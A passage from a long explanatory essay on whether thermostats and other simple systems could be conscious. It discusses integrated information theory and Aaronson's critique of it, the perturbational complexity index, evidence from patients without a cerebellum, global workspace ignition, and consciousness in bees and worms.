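This answers the charge of evasion only in part, because someone still has to decide which resemblances count. Helmut, for example, could say he cares about things in proportion to how closely their eyes resemble his family's. Tomasik accepts that such choices are ultimately arbitrary and that people have to decide what they care about. The blog post's writer wants a reason that doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes. If no such reason exists, Tomasik's answer may be as good as any; otherwise, the post's question remains open.

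Even a very small moral weight can add up across many systems. If a thermostat mattered a billionth as much as a person, ten billion thermostats would together matter as much as ten people, even if they were not connected.

It is doubtful that the set point is the thermostat's own preference. The owner chose it, and Dennett's example of the same mechanism controlling a water tank suggests that nothing inside the device makes the set point about warmth. Turning the dial down to the temperature of a cold room would also satisfy the supposed preference, without warming the room.

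## A camera sensor and a grid of logic gates

Suppose a photodiode, a component that responds to light, faces a blank screen and beeps whenever the screen lights up, while a person beside it says "light" or "dark". Both tell the screen's two states apart, but presumably only the person sees anything. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi used this comparison to introduce integrated information theory, the most developed attempt to identify which connections between parts matter for experience.

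In *An information integration theory of consciousness*, Tononi (2004) argues that the first difference is how many alternatives each observer rules out. The photodiode has two possible states, so entering one of them gives 1 bit of information, the same as a coin toss. The person could have seen any frame of any film, and seeing plain darkness rules out all of them.

A digital camera shows that this can't be the only difference. Its sensor might have a million photodiodes, which together can be in 2 to the power of 1,000,000 states, a number with 301,030 digits. That is enough for a different state for every frame of every film, yet hardly anyone thinks the camera sees them. Tononi argues that it doesn't because its photodiodes do not affect one another. If someone cut the sensor into a million pieces, each with one photodiode, each would respond to light exactly as before. By contrast,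 cutting the connections between the two halves of a person's brain seems to leave two subjects, each with a smaller range of experiences.

The sensor is like the warehouse of unconnected thermostats. An outside observer can treat it as one system with an enormous number of states, but the states belong to the individual photodiodes. According to Tononi, a system has experience only if it has many possible states and cannot be divided into independent parts without losing something.

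### Working out the measure

Balduzzi and Tononi (2008) turn this idea into a calculation in *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems*. They measure how much can be inferred about a system's previous state from its present state, and compare that with how much can be inferred from its parts separately. In one of their simplest examples, two units, A and B, each copy the other's state from one tick earlier.

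| Previous state | Present state |
|---|---|
| A off, B off | A off, B off |
| A off, B on | A on, B off |
| A on, B off | A off, B on |
| A on, B on | A on, B on |

If A is now on and B is off, only the second row could have led to this state. That identifies one of four possible pasts, so the pair's current state gives 2 bits of information about its past. To measure the information from A alone, we treat any signal from B as random noise. A is on because B was on, so A's current state gives 0 bits about A's own past. The same is true of B. The pair gives 2 bits that its parts don't, so its integrated information, written φ, is 2 bits.

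The two thermostats that store a bit by warming each other's sensors give the same result if they switch at the same time. Each does the opposite of what the other just did, so you can infer the other's previous state as well as if it had been copied.

With two such pairs and no connection between them, the present state of all four units gives 4 bits of information. But each pair already gives 2 bits by itself, so φ for the four units is 0. Separating every unit from its partner would give 4 bits instead, so φ has to be calculated across the division where the parts affect each other least, which Tononi calls the weakest link. In the camera sensor, each photodiode accounts for its own bit of the image, so the whole adds no information and φ is again 0.

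The value can depend on the system's current state as well as its wiring. Suppose there are three AND gates, each of which reads the other two. If exactly one gate is on, only one of the eight possible previous states could have produced the current state, so the current state gives 3 bits of information about the previous one. If all three are off, four previous states could have produced the current state, so it gives only 1 bit.

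Choosing units that are too large can also give a misleadingly high value. Suppose one 100-bit computer memory copies another. If each memory counts as one unit, they seem to integrate 100 bits. But each bit in the second memory copies only the matching bit in the first, so the system is a hundred separate pairs, and the whole integrates nothing.

### The current version

In this early version, a pair of units has a φ of 1 bit even if one unit only copies the other and sends nothing back. In the current version, set out in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022), such a pair has a φ of 0, because each part of a system must now both affect the rest and be affected by it.

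The formula has changed too. The information that a system's present state gives about a possible next state is

p × log₂(p/q)

where p is the probability of that next state given the present one, and q is its probability averaged over every state the system could now be in. For the pair that copies perfectly, p is 1 and q is 1/4, which gives 2. If faults made the expected state follow only half the time, the result would be 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.25), or 0.5. Halving the reliability therefore removes three-quarters of the information.

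To measure integration, the theory replaces the signals across a cut with noise and uses the resulting probability in place of q. It does this for both the past and the future and keeps the smaller value. When overlapping groups of units have a φ above zero, only the group with the highest φ counts as a subject. Albantakis and colleagues describe a network of six units in which four are slightly more integrated than all six, so the theory counts only those four as the subject.

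A second quantity, capital Φ, represents how much experience the subject has. It adds up how each group of units inside the subject constrains other groups, and how those constraints overlap. Six units in a ring, each copying the one before, have a Φ of 7.65. Six units with many varied cross-connections have a Φ of 6,747. If the six units form three tightly linked pairs with only weak links between them, they are three small subjects instead of one, according to the theory.

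More connections do not always mean a higher Φ. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (2014), which presents the previous version of the theory, describes five OR gates with every gate connected to all five, including itself. This network has 25 connections, but its Φ is low because all the gates do the same thing. Another network of five gates has only 15 connections, but its Φ is high because each gate has a different set of inputs. Of the three senses of complexity, organisation is therefore the one that matters in this theory.

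### A little experience in a small loop

In the current theory, the row of ten switches described earlier has a φ of zero because its signals all run one way, and a row of ten billion would too. Joining the ends into a loop makes φ positive, but making the loop longer doesn't increase it.

*From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* also describes a two-part photodiode that the theory counts as conscious. One part detects light. The other stores whether the detector was on and, if it was, makes the detector more sensitive at the next step. The device has a Φ of 1, which would drop to 0 without the connection from the second part back to the first.

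The experience would be little more than "this rather than not this". It would not be an experience of light, because a temperature sensor with the same internal connections would have the same experience. Brette argued that a thermostat has no access to temperature. The theory is consistent with that claim, but under it a suitably wired thermostat could still feel something.

Christof Koch, a neuroscientist who has worked with Tononi, says in *Is Consciousness Everywhere?* that the theory has no "magical threshold" at which experience switches on. He thinks that even a bacterium probably has a tiny amount of experience, which disappears when the bacterium breaks up. A system still needs connections in both directions, but two units are enough for that. If the connection back to the first unit rarely affected what that unit did, φ would be close to zero, and it would rise as the connection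 had more effect.

Two wires can therefore be enough to produce experience, which counts against the objection from addition. The threshold reply also has a problem, because the pair of thermostats that stores a bit would already have a little experience.

Supporters of integrated information theory still deny that everything is conscious. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness: Here, There but Not Everywhere*, argue that heaps of sand, groups of people and networks whose signals run only one way are not conscious. On their view, a heap of sand can lack consciousness even if some of its atoms are conscious.

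A system's behavior doesn't show whether it qualifies. Albantakis and colleagues compare three electronic tollbooths that open the gate after eight coins. Each has three internal units and steps through the same cycle of eight states. One has a Φ of 21.01 and another 3.64. The third is not a single subject, because one of its units affects the other two but is not affected by them. A functionalist would probably treat the three as the same, but under the theory they differ in experience because their wiring differs.

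Tononi and Koch draw the same conclusion about computers, which they think would experience next to nothing even while faithfully simulating a human brain. The same would be true of a conventional processor made of thermostats, whatever program it ran. But a network of thermostats richly connected in both directions could have a great deal of experience, even if it did nothing useful.

### Aaronson's counterexample

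The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks this last consequence refutes the theory. In his 2014 blog post *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist*, he describes systems that do simple arithmetic but would have more integrated information than a brain.

A small version uses two numbers, a and b, each between 0 and 4. The system replaces them with a + b and a + 2b, subtracting 5 until each result is between 0 and 4 again. If b stays fixed and a varies, the second result runs through all five values. If a stays fixed and b varies, the first result does the same. Each half of the system therefore sends the other log₂5, or about 2.3 bits, which is the most it could send.

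Aaronson extends this to n numbers, choosing the formulas so that every group of results depends as strongly as possible on every group of inputs. After he adjusts the system slightly to deal with an ambiguity in the early definition, its integrated information equals half of all the information it contains. With about 10¹⁴ numbers, which he thinks existing computers could handle, the system would have more integrated information than any plausible value for a human brain, even though DVD players use the same kind of calculation to correct errors on scratched discs.

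Each of these results depends on all the inputs at once, whereas a real logic gate has only a few wires. To meet this objection, Aaronson uses expander graphs, which are networks in which any group of gates, up to a certain size, connects to a larger group. Three wires per gate are enough, and the gates can all be XOR gates, which with two inputs are on when exactly one input is on. He is "100% confident" that such a network is not conscious.

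Another possible objection is that these calculations run in one direction and stop. Aaronson suggests repeatedly feeding the results back in as the next inputs, which adds feedback but leaves the arithmetic just as simple.

How fast integration grows with size depends on the wiring. These figures ignore constant factors:

| Number of gates | Line | Square grid | Expander |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
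| 10,000 | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

The pattern follows from how many connections have to be cut to divide each network in half. A line of any length needs only one cut. A grid of a million gates has 1,000 rows, so a cut down the middle goes through about 1,000 connections. Halving an expander always cuts a number of connections proportional to its size. The grid's value grows more slowly than the expander's, but it has no upper limit either. A grid would need about 10²⁸ gates to reach a value of 10¹⁴.

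### Staring at a blank wall

Tononi sent Aaronson a fourteen-page reply, which Aaronson quotes and answers in *Giulio Tononi and Me*. Tononi accepted the result and added that the expander was unnecessary, because a square grid of XOR gates would also be conscious.

Tononi argued that common sense should not decide the matter, since people once found it obvious that the Sun went round the Earth. Aaronson replied that a definition has to fit the clearest cases before anyone can trust it on hard ones. If a new thermometer showed boiling water as colder than ice, people would conclude that it did not measure temperature. Among the clear cases, Aaronson counts people as conscious and walls and error-correcting codes as not conscious.

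A commenter called Adam objected to the comparison because each of us can feel experience only in ourselves, whereas we can feel heat in many things. If people could detect heat only in an electric kettle, they might decide that a frying pan could never be hot because it has no plug. Aaronson agreed, but said that a theory has to match the observable signs of consciousness, such as intelligence. This supports his case against the grid, which shows no such signs, but it also makes his test depend on behaviour that a conscious creature might lack.

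Tononi also appealed to evidence from the brain. The cerebellum, at the back of the head, has about 69 billion neurons, more than four times as many as the cerebral cortex, yet removing it hardly affects a person's consciousness. The theory can explain this because the cerebellum's modules have few connections with one another. Aaronson asks how Tononi knows that the cerebellum has no separate experience. If we can rely on common sense to answer that, we should also be able to rely on it for the grid.

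This is Aaronson's best argument, but it leaves Tononi with some evidence. A patient without a cerebellum can still describe what they see and feel, and any theory of where in the brain that patient's experience comes from has to explain why. Tononi can count his theory's explanation as a success without knowing whether the cerebellum is conscious on its own. But this evidence is only about the patient's experience, so it gives no reason to think that a grid of logic gates is conscious.

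Tononi argued that seeing a blank wall is a richer experience than it seems. Someone looking at it is aware of many places at once, some left or right of others, some close together and some far apart. He thought a physical system must create these relations through the way its parts affect one another, and that a grid suits this because its parts are related in the same pattern.

Aaronson joked that feeling something when you see a wall doesn't mean that it feels like something to be a wall. In a later post, *Integrated Information Theory*, he apologised for suggesting that Tononi or Koch would make that mistake. His better reply was that a person looking at a rope also has a structured experience, of points ordered from left to right, yet the theory gives a long line of gates hardly any integration. Having the same structure as an experience therefore can't be enough to make something conscious.

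Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) offer a newer defence in *Integrated information theory*. They think a high Φ need not mean a lot of consciousness. A fuller description would also include how much the experience changes over time and how complex its structure is. A grid whose gates are all off would have a high Φ, but its experience would never change and would consist only of empty space. They regard this as a minimal form of consciousness, however large the grid.

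This makes the grid less alarming, although the theory still implies that it has an experience. The defence also works best when the grid's states aren't changing. In the version where Aaronson feeds the results back in, they keep changing, so Barrett and colleagues could no longer say that the experience stays the same. They would have to rely on the simplicity of the wiring, and there is no agreed way to compare that with the complexity of a person's experience.

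### Tests on people

Supporters of integrated information theory and of global workspace theory agreed on a set of experiments for which the two theories made different predictions. The Cogitate Consortium ran the experiments and published the results in *Nature* in 2025. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The researchers recorded brain activity with scanners, with magnetic sensors outside the head and, in some patients, with electrodes inside the skull.

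Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would represent an image and stay synchronised with one another for as long as it was visible. Global workspace theory predicted a burst of activity in the front of the brain when the image appeared and another when it disappeared. Some activity at the back did last as long as the image, but the researchers did not find lasting synchronisation there. The front carried only some of the information about what people saw, and the researchers found little sign of the second burst. Both theories got some things right but failed an important prediction.

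The failed prediction counts against what Tononi's side expected of the brain, but nobody had calculated the prediction from φ, and nobody could have. Barrett and colleagues point out that researchers have never computed the theory's quantities for a real physical system, only for small models with units that switch in step.

The calculation of Φ assumes that a system's next state depends only on its present one. In the usual models of the brain, the next state also depends on earlier ones, and the theory has no rule for this case, so Φ has no defined value for a brain. The calculation also needs units with a fixed number of states, but the voltage across a neuron's membrane varies continuously. Researchers would also have to try every way of grouping the brain's matter into units, from whole regions down to particles, and every possible length of time step.

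Even for a system with fixed units, finding the weakest link is a huge task. There are 31 ways to split six units into two groups, but about 10⁹⁰ ways to split 300. Aaronson suspects that even a good approximation would be extremely hard to compute, though his argument doesn't rely on this.

Experimenters therefore use substitutes, such as the perturbational complexity index, which measures how varied the brain's response to a magnetic pulse is. Barrett and colleagues call these proxies rather than approximations. Someone who calculates a rocket's path with Newton's laws can estimate how far the answer might be from Einstein's, but nobody can say how far a proxy is from Φ when Φ is undefined. In simple models, different proxies often move in opposite directions.

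### Whether the theory is testable

In September 2023, critics signed an open letter calling the theory pseudoscience. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *Integrated information theory as pseudoscience?* (2023), they complained about misleading media coverage and the theory's many untestable claims. Other researchers objected to the label, including Anil Seth, who later co-wrote the 2026 paper with Barrett. The critics and Tononi's group continued the dispute in papers published in 2025.

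Part of the disagreement comes from using one name for two claims. Barrett and colleagues distinguish a weak version, in which integration and variety in brain activity help explain when people are conscious, from a strong version, in which experience is identical to the structure the theory calculates, in any physical system. Only the strong version has consequences for thermostats. The experiments on people support the weak version to some extent, though other theories can explain many of the same results.

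The strong version is difficult to test because systems with different wiring can behave the same way. A network with no loops can copy the behaviour of one with loops, at least for a limited number of steps. If that behaviour includes answers to questions about experience, both networks will give the same answers, even though only one of them is conscious according to the theory. An experiment that relied on those answers could not show that the theory was right.

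"Pseudoscience" still seems too strong, because integrated information theory makes at least one unusual prediction that researchers could try to test in a person. According to the theory, a silent neuron contributes to experience as long as it is able to fire, and stops contributing if it loses that ability. If researchers temporarily disabled a group of neurons that were already silent, brain activity would not change at that moment. A theory based only on activity would therefore predict no immediate change in experience, but integrated information theory predicts one. The test would be difficult because the person would have to report the change without the disabled neurons affecting the report in some other way.

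## Human and animal brains

About four-fifths of the neurons in a human brain are in the cerebellum. If experience depended on the number of neurons, people without a cerebellum should have very little of it. These people are useful to study because, unlike thermostats, they can often say what they feel.

### The number of neurons

In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) counted the neurons of one African elephant and compared the results with the usual figures for humans.

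| Neurons, in billions | Whole brain | Cerebellum | Cerebral cortex | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 86 | 69 | 16.3 | 0.7 |
| African elephant | 257 | 250.7 | 5.6 | 0.7 |

An elephant has three times as many neurons as a person but only a third as many in its cortex. The team thinks the number in the cortex explains why humans have greater cognitive abilities, which is a claim about intelligence rather than experience.

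The popular figure of 86 billion neurons in the human brain is less certain than its popularity suggests. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traces it to four men's brains, which had between 79 and 95 billion neurons each. Another group used the same method on five women's brains and found between 62 and 72 billion, a difference nobody has explained.

Some people are born without a cerebellum. *Two Curious Cases of Complete Cerebellar Agenesis* (Leck and Pickett, 2021) describes a 55-year-old accountant who went to doctors with back pain. She had slurred speech and lifelong poor balance, and had broken bones in falls, but her strength and sensation were normal. The other patient, a retired mechanic of 70, had headaches and very slurred speech. Boyd's *Cerebellar agenesis revisited* describes H.C., a manual labourer who died in 1939 at 76. After his death, doctors discovered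 by chance that his cerebellum was only a small nodule.

In *Small but Mighty*, Fiez and Stoodley (2024) call it a "neuromyth" that people without a cerebellum are unimpaired. Every well-studied case shows problems with both movement and thinking, such as late walking and delayed language. *Absence of associative motor learning and impaired time perception* (2018) describes a 26-year-old woman with no cerebellum who had difficulty judging time and did not show a basic kind of learned movement.

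A person can evidently experience back pain and headaches without a cerebellum, which normally holds most of the brain's neurons. A brain that grows without one may organise itself differently, but Tononi and Koch point out that adults who lose most of their cerebellum to a stroke don't complain of reduced consciousness either. These cases count against using the total number of neurons as a measure of experience. They don't show that a small number is enough, because more than 16 billion neurons remain.

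### How the cerebellum is wired

The cerebellum also has a huge number of connections, so their number doesn't explain the difference either. Their arrangement may be a better explanation. The cerebellum's modules have few links with one another, while areas of the cortex do different jobs and constantly affect one another. Tononi illustrated this with a simulated network of three modules, each containing eight closely connected units. Each module integrated 20 bits of information by itself. Adding more modules of this kind would produce more small systems instead of one large one.

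The cerebellum also lacks a loop that keeps a signal going. According to *Specific mechanisms linking network information processing to the generation of qualia*, feedback within its circuits is only inhibitory, so an input can't start activity that sustains itself there. In this respect, the cerebellum is more like the row of ten switches described earlier, where a pulse soon disappears, than the loop.

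The contrast between the cerebellum and the cortex shouldn't be exaggerated. Fiez and Stoodley emphasise that the two exchange signals in both directions. *The complexity of the stream of consciousness* found that some features of cerebellar activity vary with a person's level of consciousness. The cerebellum might contribute to experience, or its activity might change only because the cortex is sending it different signals. People born without a cerebellum are still conscious, so any contribution it makes isn't essential.

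### When the same brain loses experience

In dreamless sleep, a person has almost exactly the same neurons and connections as an hour earlier, but apparently no experience. General anaesthesia has a similar effect. The brain remains active in early sleep, so the neurons haven't simply stopped working. In a generalised seizure, which involves both sides of the brain, neurons fire intensely and in step, and the person loses consciousness.

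Tononi and Koch say that in deep sleep, some kinds of anaesthesia and generalised seizures, interactions between parts of the cortex become weaker and more uniform. A wiring diagram therefore can't show by itself whether a brain has experience at a given moment. If experience requires a minimum of organisation, that minimum must concern what the connections can do at the time.

Experience may not disappear in these states, since a person who wakes up and reports nothing might have had an experience and forgotten it. Researchers have to rely on such reports, but they can make forgetting less likely by asking as soon as the person wakes.

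### The perturbational complexity index

*A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior* (Casali et al., 2013) introduced the perturbational complexity index (PCI), which is high when a magnetic pulse affects many areas of the cortex and those areas respond differently from one another. A person doesn't have to see, hear, move or follow instructions to be tested.

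1. A magnetic coil outside the head produces a brief pulse, which activates a small area of cortex.
2. Electrodes on the scalp record the brain's electrical response for the next 300 milliseconds. Researchers repeat the pulse many times and average the responses.
3. A computer estimates which parts of the cortex produced the signals, and a statistical test separates real responses from background activity.
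4. The result is a table with a row for each place in the cortex and a column for each moment. An entry is 1 if that place was responding at that moment, and 0 if it wasn't.
5. A compression method, like those that make computer files smaller, measures how much of the table repeats itself.
6. A final correction allows for how many entries are 1.

The compression step works on the whole table, but a short row shows the idea. Starting at the left, the step repeatedly cuts off the shortest piece that has not already appeared. A piece has already appeared if a copy of it starts further left, even if the two overlap. Anything left at the end counts as one more piece.

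| Row | How it divides | Pieces |
|---|---|---|
| 0000000000000000 | 0, 000000000000000 | 2 |
| 0101010101010101 | 0, 1, 01010101010101 | 3 |
| 0110100011110010 | 0, 1, 10, 100, 0111, 1001, 0 | 7 |

The second and third rows have eight 1s each, but the third is harder to compress because it repeats itself less. If a table has L entries and divides into c pieces, then

PCI = c × log₂L / (L × H)

where H depends on the proportion of 1s, and equals 1 when exactly half the entries are 1. A table of a million entries, half of them 1, would have to divide into about 27,600 pieces to score 0.55, the average for healthy people who are awake. A large random table would score close to 1.

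Casali and colleagues illustrate this with one volunteer. When the volunteer was awake, a pulse set off a varied series of responses across the cortex, with a PCI of 0.51. During dreamless sleep, the same pulse caused only a brief local response, with a PCI of 0.21. A stronger pulse reached much of the sleeping cortex, but many areas stayed active together for a few hundred milliseconds. The PCI was still only 0.23, because a widespread response is easy to compress if every area does the same thing.

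### Results in sleep, anaesthesia and brain injury

The study included 32 healthy people and 20 patients with brain injuries, with 208 recording sessions in all.

| State | People | Range of PCI |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy and awake | 32 | 0.44–0.67 |
| Dreamless sleep | 6 | 0.18–0.28 |
| Midazolam (a sedative) | 6 | 0.23–0.31 |
| Xenon (an anaesthetic) | 6 | 0.12–0.31 |
| Propofol (an anaesthetic) | 6 | 0.13–0.30 |
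| Vegetative state | 6 | 0.19–0.31 |
| Minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.32–0.49 |
| Recovered from a minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.37–0.52 |
| Locked-in syndrome | 2 | 0.51–0.62 |

Patients in a vegetative state may open their eyes but show no signs of awareness. Minimally conscious patients show some signs, such as following an object with their eyes. People with locked-in syndrome are fully aware but almost completely paralysed. The two in this study could communicate only by moving their eyes up and down, but they scored as high as healthy people.

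Healthy people scored no higher than 0.31 when unconscious, which became the cut-off, and no lower than 0.44 when fully awake. Six people under light propofol sedation scored in between, from 0.34 to 0.42, and one volunteer scored 0.39 while falling asleep. The same volunteer scored 0.46 during a later stage of sleep and reported a dream on waking. These results fit a gradual change better than a sudden one, though a smooth change in the index could still accompany a sudden change in experience.

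Casarotto and colleagues (2016), in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, tested the index on 150 people who could confirm whether they had been conscious, including healthy people and patients with brain injuries. The researchers chose the cut-off to fit this group, which makes it less impressive that it separated the conscious and unconscious conditions without error.

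The index was harder to test on patients who could not communicate. It detected consciousness in 36 of the 38 (94.7%) who were minimally conscious. Nine of the 43 in a vegetative state also had high scores. These nine may have experiences they can't express, or the index may be wrong about them. They showed no behavioural signs of consciousness, so their behaviour can't show which explanation is right.

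Researchers have since tried to reduce this uncertainty. *The perturbational complexity index detects capacity for consciousness* (2023) reports that the index can detect this capacity in patients recovering from brain injury before they start to respond. This supports the idea that high scores are meaningful, but a patient who responds a week after the test may not have been conscious during it. *Covert brain complexity in the intensive care unit* describes using the test on a critically ill patient who appeared to be in a vegetative state.

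*Sleep-like cortical OFF-periods disrupt causality and complexity in the brain* (Rosanova, Fecchio and colleagues, 2018) offers an explanation for low scores in unresponsive patients. After a pulse, parts of the cortex briefly fall silent, as they do in sleep, which interrupts the chain of responses. A damaged brain may therefore have many working neurons and still be unable to produce a complex response.

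Unresponsiveness is also a poor guide to experience under anaesthesia. Xenon and propofol commonly produce a state like dreamless sleep, but people given ketamine may have experiences even though they can't respond, as *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* explains. The index still needs testing in more varied groups of patients, and doctors need to know its normal range at different ages and after different injuries, according to *A methodological guideline for consciousness assessment via neural electrophysiological activity*.

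### Why the cut-off does not apply to machines

A score of 0.31 is on a scale made for human brains. It depends on the pulse, the electrodes, the statistical test and the 300 milliseconds of recording. If the thermostats in the shed take ten minutes to respond, a 300-millisecond recording will show no response. Someone could record them for a month instead, but would then have to choose a new cut-off.

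Researchers chose the human cut-off by comparing the index with people's reports of their experiences. Nobody can get such reports from thermostats or the four-neuron workspace. Tononi and Koch warn that signs of consciousness found in healthy adults may not apply to infants or to animals very different from humans, and they think such signs certainly don't apply to machines.

A high score can also come from a very simple rule. Imagine a long row of switches, each of which looks at itself and its two neighbours at every tick. If the switch on its left is off, it turns on when it or the switch on its right is on. If the switch on its left is on, it does the opposite. Starting with a single switch on, the first five patterns are:

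| Tick | Pattern |
|---|---|
| 0 | 000010000 |
| 1 | 000111000 |
| 2 | 001100100 |
| 3 | 011011110 |
| 4 | 110010001 |

Much of the pattern becomes irregular as it spreads, so a table of it is hard to compress. A person could build a row of several hundred switches from thermostats, and it would probably score above 0.31. Few people would conclude from that score alone that the row was conscious.

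The index is useful in people because their brains are alike in so many other ways. Similarly, pilots can rely on the takeoff speed for one kind of aircraft, but that speed doesn't apply to cars. The human results support one part of the threshold reply, because they suggest that a brain needs varied interaction between its parts to have experience. They don't show that anything else with such interaction has experience.

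### Global ignition

A person's brain can also react suddenly to a small change in what they see. According to global workspace theory, a stimulus becomes conscious when activity spreads rapidly through a network that includes the front and sides of the brain and then sustains itself. Supporters of the theory call this global ignition.

In a 2007 experiment, Antoine Del Cul, Sylvain Baillet and Stanislas Dehaene showed people a digit for 16 milliseconds, followed by letters that could hide it. People usually didn't see the digit when the letters came almost immediately, but usually did when the delay was longer. The brain's early responses grew gradually as the delay increased. A later and much more widespread response, beginning about 270 milliseconds after the digit, increased more abruptly, in line with people's reports of seeing it.

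Feedback can produce such an abrupt change. Suppose that at each step a group of neurons multiplies its activity by 1.5 and then loses 2 units to inhibition. Its activity can't fall below 0 or rise above 10.

| Step | Starting at 3.9 | Starting at 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 1.4 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 9.8 |
| 11 | 0 | 10 |

At exactly 4, growth and loss balance, as gain and loss do at a laser's threshold. A slightly weaker signal dies away, and a slightly stronger one grows until it reaches the limit.

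Ignition is good evidence that a small change in a brain can have a large effect. But the brain has the same neurons and connections on both sides of this threshold. The person is also awake throughout and presumably sees the screen even when they miss the digit. Ignition may explain why one thing enters a person's experience, but it doesn't show how complex a system must be to have any experience at all.

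Ignition may not be necessary for experience. Tononi and Koch point out that the P300, an electrical wave that researchers often treat as a sign of ignition, can be missing when people dream and is missing in some patients with brain damage who can communicate. The wave might have more to do with reporting what one saw than with seeing it.

### Is the link with complexity tenuous?

In *On the Conflation of Consciousness and Cognitive Complexity*, Schleisman and Levin (2026) argue that the evidence linking consciousness to complexity is weak. They consider only humans, so that they don't have to assume which animals or machines are conscious. Humans differ greatly in brain structure, the information they receive and what they can do. If consciousness depended on complexity, it should vary with these differences, but they see no clear sign that it does.

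Their first example is Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing at 19 months. A teacher taught her to communicate by forming letters on her palm, and she became the first deafblind person in the United States to earn a college degree. Her writing describes a rich inner life. Her case shows that experience doesn't require sight or hearing, but losing two senses doesn't make the rest of the brain simple. The sleeping volunteer with a PCI of 0.46 was dreaming with closed eyes and very little sensory input.

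Another person, known as EG, was born without a left temporal lobe, which usually has a major role in language. EG still completed graduate school and learned Russian well enough to dream in it. The case is good evidence against the idea that language, or experience, requires one standard arrangement of the brain. But EG had most of a brain. Even if the missing lobe would have held a tenth of the cortex's neurons, more than 14 billion cortical neurons would remain.

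The most startling example is a 44-year-old tax professional with hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain. Schleisman and Levin say he had only about 5% of a brain, a figure they take from a popular article published by McGill University. The figure isn't a count of neurons, and the space brain tissue fills is a poor guide to how much of it still works, because fluid can press the tissue into a thin layer without destroying an equal share of its cells. Even 5% of the usual number of neurons would be about 4.3 billion, more than 4,000 times as many as a honeybee has.

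None of the three cases therefore shows low complexity in the sense that matters here. The argument's form is also a problem, because on the threshold reply everyone above the minimum can have experience, however far above it they are. Similarly, aircraft travelling at 30 and 60 metres per second are both flying. To test whether there is a minimum, researchers must study brains whose complexity falls very low. In sleep and anaesthesia, experience seems to disappear when complexity falls that low.

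Schleisman and Levin are more persuasive when they argue that behaviour can be a poor guide to the mind behind it. A warehouse worker who follows instructions from a scanner all day may repeat a few simple movements, and an alien who saw nothing else might badly underestimate the worker's mind. Locked-in patients do even less, yet they have high PCI scores. Those scores support the point about behaviour, but they also count against the claim that complexity doesn't matter, because the brain inside a paralysed body can still be very complex.

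*Human consciousness and cognition go hand in hand* concludes nearly the opposite from similar evidence. When people say they saw nothing at all, they usually do no better than chance at identifying what was on the screen. Together with results from the PCI, this suggests that people need consciousness for most purposeful behaviour. Blindsight is an exception, but these results make it harder to treat complex abilities and consciousness as unrelated.

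Schleisman and Levin also suggest that consciousness may depend on the brainstem, at the base of the brain, which monitors the state of the body. They know of nobody who has lived to adulthood without one. This is weak evidence, because the brainstem also controls breathing, so a person without one would die even if it played no part in consciousness. The brainstem could also be necessary for waking the cortex without having experiences itself.

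Children with hydranencephaly, who are born with little or no cortex, are a better case for their view. Some of them still smile, cry and seem to prefer certain people. If they feel something, a human brain can have experience with a small fraction of the usual neurons, since a typical brain has only about 700 million outside the cortex and cerebellum. The children can't describe what they feel, so the conclusion depends on how much can be inferred from their behaviour. A confirmed case would mean that any minimum number of neurons needed for experience is much lower, but it wouldn't show that there is no minimum.

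### Honeybees and worms

A honeybee has between 800,000 and a million neurons. Tononi and Koch note that these neurons are as varied as those of the human cortex and form feedback circuits up to ten times as dense. Bees also learn and behave flexibly. But people can type or grip an object without thinking about each movement, so skilful behaviour isn't always conscious. Tononi and Koch leave open whether the central complex, a structure in the middle of the bee's brain, is more like the human cortex or the cerebellum.

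In 2016, the philosopher Colin Klein and the neuroscientist Andrew Barron argued that insects probably have experience because their brains combine information about the body, its needs and its surroundings into a single model, which they use to decide where to go. A hungry bee, for example, can fly to a place where it found food before. In vertebrates, they think, structures in the midbrain build this kind of model, so a large cortex isn't necessary for experience.

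Barron and Klein did not think the same of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which is about a millimetre long. Its most common form has 302 neurons, and scientists published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986. The worm can learn to associate smells with food. When it is hungry, it moves around more and follows chemical traces, but Barron and Klein found no evidence that it searches for something it can't currently sense.

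This criterion is principled because it depends on what a nervous system does, not how many cells it has. But a robot vacuum cleaner can also map a room, monitor its battery and return to a charger that it can't detect from where it is. Barron and Klein would have to either accept that the robot might have experience or explain what the bee's model has that the robot's lacks.

Other researchers have looked for signs of emotion in bees. In 2011 a team at Newcastle University trained honeybees to expect sugar after smelling one mixture of odors and bitter quinine after smelling a second. They then shook some of the bees for a minute to simulate a predator attacking the hive. The shaken bees were less willing to extend their mouthparts for some of the mixtures in between the two, as though they expected quinine. Anxious people also tend to interpret ambiguous signs pessimistically. The result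 shows that the bees' state affected their choices, but not that they felt anything.

The worm is a harder test for the science of consciousness than the bee. Researchers have mapped nearly all the connections between its neurons, can watch many of those neurons at work, and can stop it moving with the same kinds of anaesthetic used on people. They still can't say whether the worm has any experience for the anaesthetic to take away.
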